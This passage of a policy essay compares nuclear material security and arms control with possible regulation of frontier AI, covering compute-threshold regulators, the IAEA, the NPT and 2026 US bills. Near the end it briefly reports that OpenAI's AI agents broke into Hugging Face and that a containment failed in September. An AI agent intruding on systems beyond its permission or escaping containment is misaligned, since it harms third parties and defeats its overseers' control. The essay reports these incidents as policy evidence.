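| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress creates a regulator for all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Agencies buy only from developers that meet the standards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
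| Industry certification | A consortium of developers sets rules and lists those that comply | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies choose their own measures, and the government offers intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting | Low | Low | None |

Under the first option, developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to plan for attacks by states and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Government hackers would test their defences. In the example penalties, the worst failures cost $10 million plus $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 per cent of yearly revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion limit after 198 days. A company that is winning a race might pay the fine and carry on, so the stronger threat is that the regulator could halt training, much as a nuclear regulator can shut down a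 reactor.

The compute threshold would also need regular lowering, because training keeps getting more efficient.

Approval for federal use affects only developers that want to sell to the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly a supplier can fall out of favour. A consortium can expel a careless developer but can't stop it from developing AI, and the study found that even industry-led systems in other fields depended on powers the government had authorised.

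Mitch and colleagues think the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers believe AI will become, so they don't recommend one option. They warn that strict rules could favour big companies or help Chinese competitors. But a government that worries mainly about theft by other states has good reason to prefer the first option, the only one the researchers expect to defend against such theft. Anthropic has said it won't commit to SL4 security unless others do, and a legal requirement would remove that obstacle, at least among American companies. The requirement would slow developers down, but a developer has little lead to protect if China can copy its model.

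### Who protects nuclear material abroad

IAEA inspectors check whether a government is diverting its own nuclear material. They do not protect plutonium from thieves, though people who want an "IAEA for AI" to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands sometimes assume they do. Rost notes that physical protection remains a national responsibility, so South Africa, for example, must stop any armed raid on a nuclear store there.

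The main treaty on the subject is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which countries began signing in 1980. It originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to material that a country uses, stores or moves at home, and to the sabotage of nuclear sites. The change took effect in 2016, after two-thirds of the members had ratified it.

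Countries that have accepted the amendment must have protection laws and a body to enforce them, punish theft and sabotage as crimes, and help one another find stolen material. No one inspects them to check that they comply. The IAEA's advice on grading and guarding material is voluntary, although countries that export nuclear material often make following it a condition of sale. A government can also invite a team of IAEA advisers, who report to it in confidence.

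The convention is weak partly because governments guard their sovereignty and partly because a country that shows foreign inspectors where its guards stand also reveals how to get past those guards. AI companies would have the same worry. One badly guarded store of nuclear material can supply a terrorist group, and similarly, a model that a company runs in data centres in several countries is only as well protected as the least secure of them.

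### Helping a rival protect its stocks

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind hundreds of tonnes of bomb material. The Soviets had relied heavily on closed cities and a feared secret police to protect it, and thieves like Smirnov showed how little protection remained once those weakened. A stolen Russian bomb could have gone off in an American city, so Congress began paying to secure the stocks of a recent enemy. The programme was named after the senators behind it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

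The United States paid for fences, detectors, vault doors, accounting equipment and the dismantling of missiles. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan and took it to Y-12 in Tennessee. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in return for economic and security assistance, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. Most of the work inside Russia stopped at the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine. The help had limits even before that, since the radiation detector that Bunn found switched off every Thursday was American.

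In a 2024 study, Jeffrey Ding examined when rivals share technology of this kind. According to Hatz's summary, he compared cases in which the United States cooperated or failed to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Sharing complex technology requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

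The rule that two people must open a vault together can be explained in a letter, but anyone who helps install a lock inside a warhead will learn how the warhead works. Similarly, an AI company can publish advice on limiting outgoing data without much risk. A "permissive action link for AI", which Ding discusses, would require each side to know a good deal about the other's chips and software.

AI adds a conflict of interest. The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues relies on rivals being able to spy on and sabotage each other's projects, and better security would make both harder. A government that followed it would have a reason to want its rival's laboratories to stay badly protected, even though criminals could then steal from them too. For many of China's best models, this conflict doesn't arise because their developers publish the weights.

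### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed a plan to the United Nations that was far more ambitious than any of these programmes. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was much less ambitious.

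| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority | Each state, under inspection if it has no bomb |
| What states with bombs give up | All their bombs, once controls work | The right to pass bombs on, plus a promise to negotiate disarmament |
| What other states give up | Bombs and their own enrichment plants | Bombs only |
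| How cheats face punishment | By the Security Council, with no veto | By the Security Council, with a veto |
| Result | Never adopted | 191 signatories |

A fairer offer might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, the lead Soviet negotiator and later foreign minister, as saying he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Neither Stalin nor Truman saw the bomb mainly as a danger they shared. In Boudreaux's account, which Hatz reports, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, which gave them a reason to work together.

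The NPT was weak at first. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary and has been accepted by about 140 states. Even the original treaty entered into force only about 25 years after the first bombs, as McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*.

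The NPT also divides countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and the second group has long resented this. An AI treaty on the same lines would probably leave the United States and China in the privileged group, and the other countries would be giving up a technology far more useful to them than nuclear weapons.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Supporters of the idea usually want an agency that sets safety standards, does research, inspects developers and helps countries cooperate.

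IAEA inspectors already work in privately owned plants, which weakens the objection that the agency deals with governments while companies develop AI. A private company owns Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and inspectors can enter it because the Japanese government accepted inspections of all the country's nuclear material. Washington could likewise accept inspections of AI companies, but it would first need legal power to make them admit inspectors. An international agency for AI would therefore depend on national regulators that mostly don't exist yet.

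A more serious problem is that people do not agree on what makes AI dangerous. Robichaud argues that the IAEA can do its work because experts know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities bring a country closer to a bomb. People who worry about AI safety fear civilian systems as much as military ones. Röhrlich replies that the IAEA's founders were just as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy. However, the founders already knew in 1957 what an atomic bomb did to a city.

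Inspectors would also have to judge models they may not understand. Rost points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but testing what an advanced model can do requires a tester who can keep up with it. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

To enforce nuclear rules, the IAEA can report a country that breaks them to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. The NPT lets a member leave on 90 days' notice, which North Korea used in 2003. In June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations, years after the violations. Detection can still help by giving other governments time to respond, but they may have less time with AI, because a developer can train a model in months, while building a bomb in secret usually takes years.

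Speed is the hardest objection to answer. Setting up the IAEA took more than a decade after the war, and inspectors were still gaining new powers in the 1990s. The rules could catch up because bomb physics hardly changed in the meantime. Many scholars in Hatz's review would rather borrow functions from several bodies, such as those for aviation and climate science, than build one agency. That might be quicker, but no combination of these bodies would guard a company's servers, so the NRC is a closer model for preventing theft.

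### Where things stand in December 2026

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
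- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is close to a licence.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at power plants. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. At the rate since early 2024, the lead among AI models would change hands about nine more times before then.

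Other governments have a little more in force. California requires frontier developers to report serious incidents but can't stop a release. The EU's AI Act is broader, but Rost notes that by early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both national authorities the Act requires. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree.

The United States and China are at least talking about AI. In January 2024, McNamara said Joe Biden's November 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping had produced a "nebulous agreement" to hold more talks on the subject. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular channel for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

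An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could matter soon. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and Washington would need a fast way to explain. By Ding's reasoning, warnings are also among the easier things for rivals to share, because they don't reveal how the model works. But the government has to know what happened before it can explain, and OpenAI took days to notice its own agents' break-in.

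### Whether rules can come before a disaster

Nuclear rules have often followed failures. The NRC rethought emergency planning after Three Mile Island. After September 2001, it went from testing each power station with a mock attack about once every eight years to once every three, according to an NRC background page. In 2007 it began to assume that attackers might come in several teams from several directions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains. Lyman recalls that in 2001 the NRC was about to let owners run their own mock attacks, until the September attacks made this politically impossible. Now, 25 years later, the commission has adopted much the same idea.

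But a disaster is not enough by itself. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of the bombing, and many early officials thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable.

Governments sometimes act without a disaster to prompt them. The NPT came more than two decades after the only use of nuclear weapons in war, and the superpowers pursued it largely because of a forecast that many more countries would soon have them. RAND's researchers describe the security rules for American chemical plants as preventive too. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of such a plant, and the government didn't wait for terrorists to attack one. In 2023 Congress let the law behind those rules expire, so the government can no longer enforce them.

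After two warnings, the break-in at Hugging Face and the failed containment in September, OpenAI rewrote its own safety rules within weeks, while Congress is still debating bills. A theft of model weights might create even less pressure to act, because a company can go years without noticing that its most dangerous model was stolen, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet.
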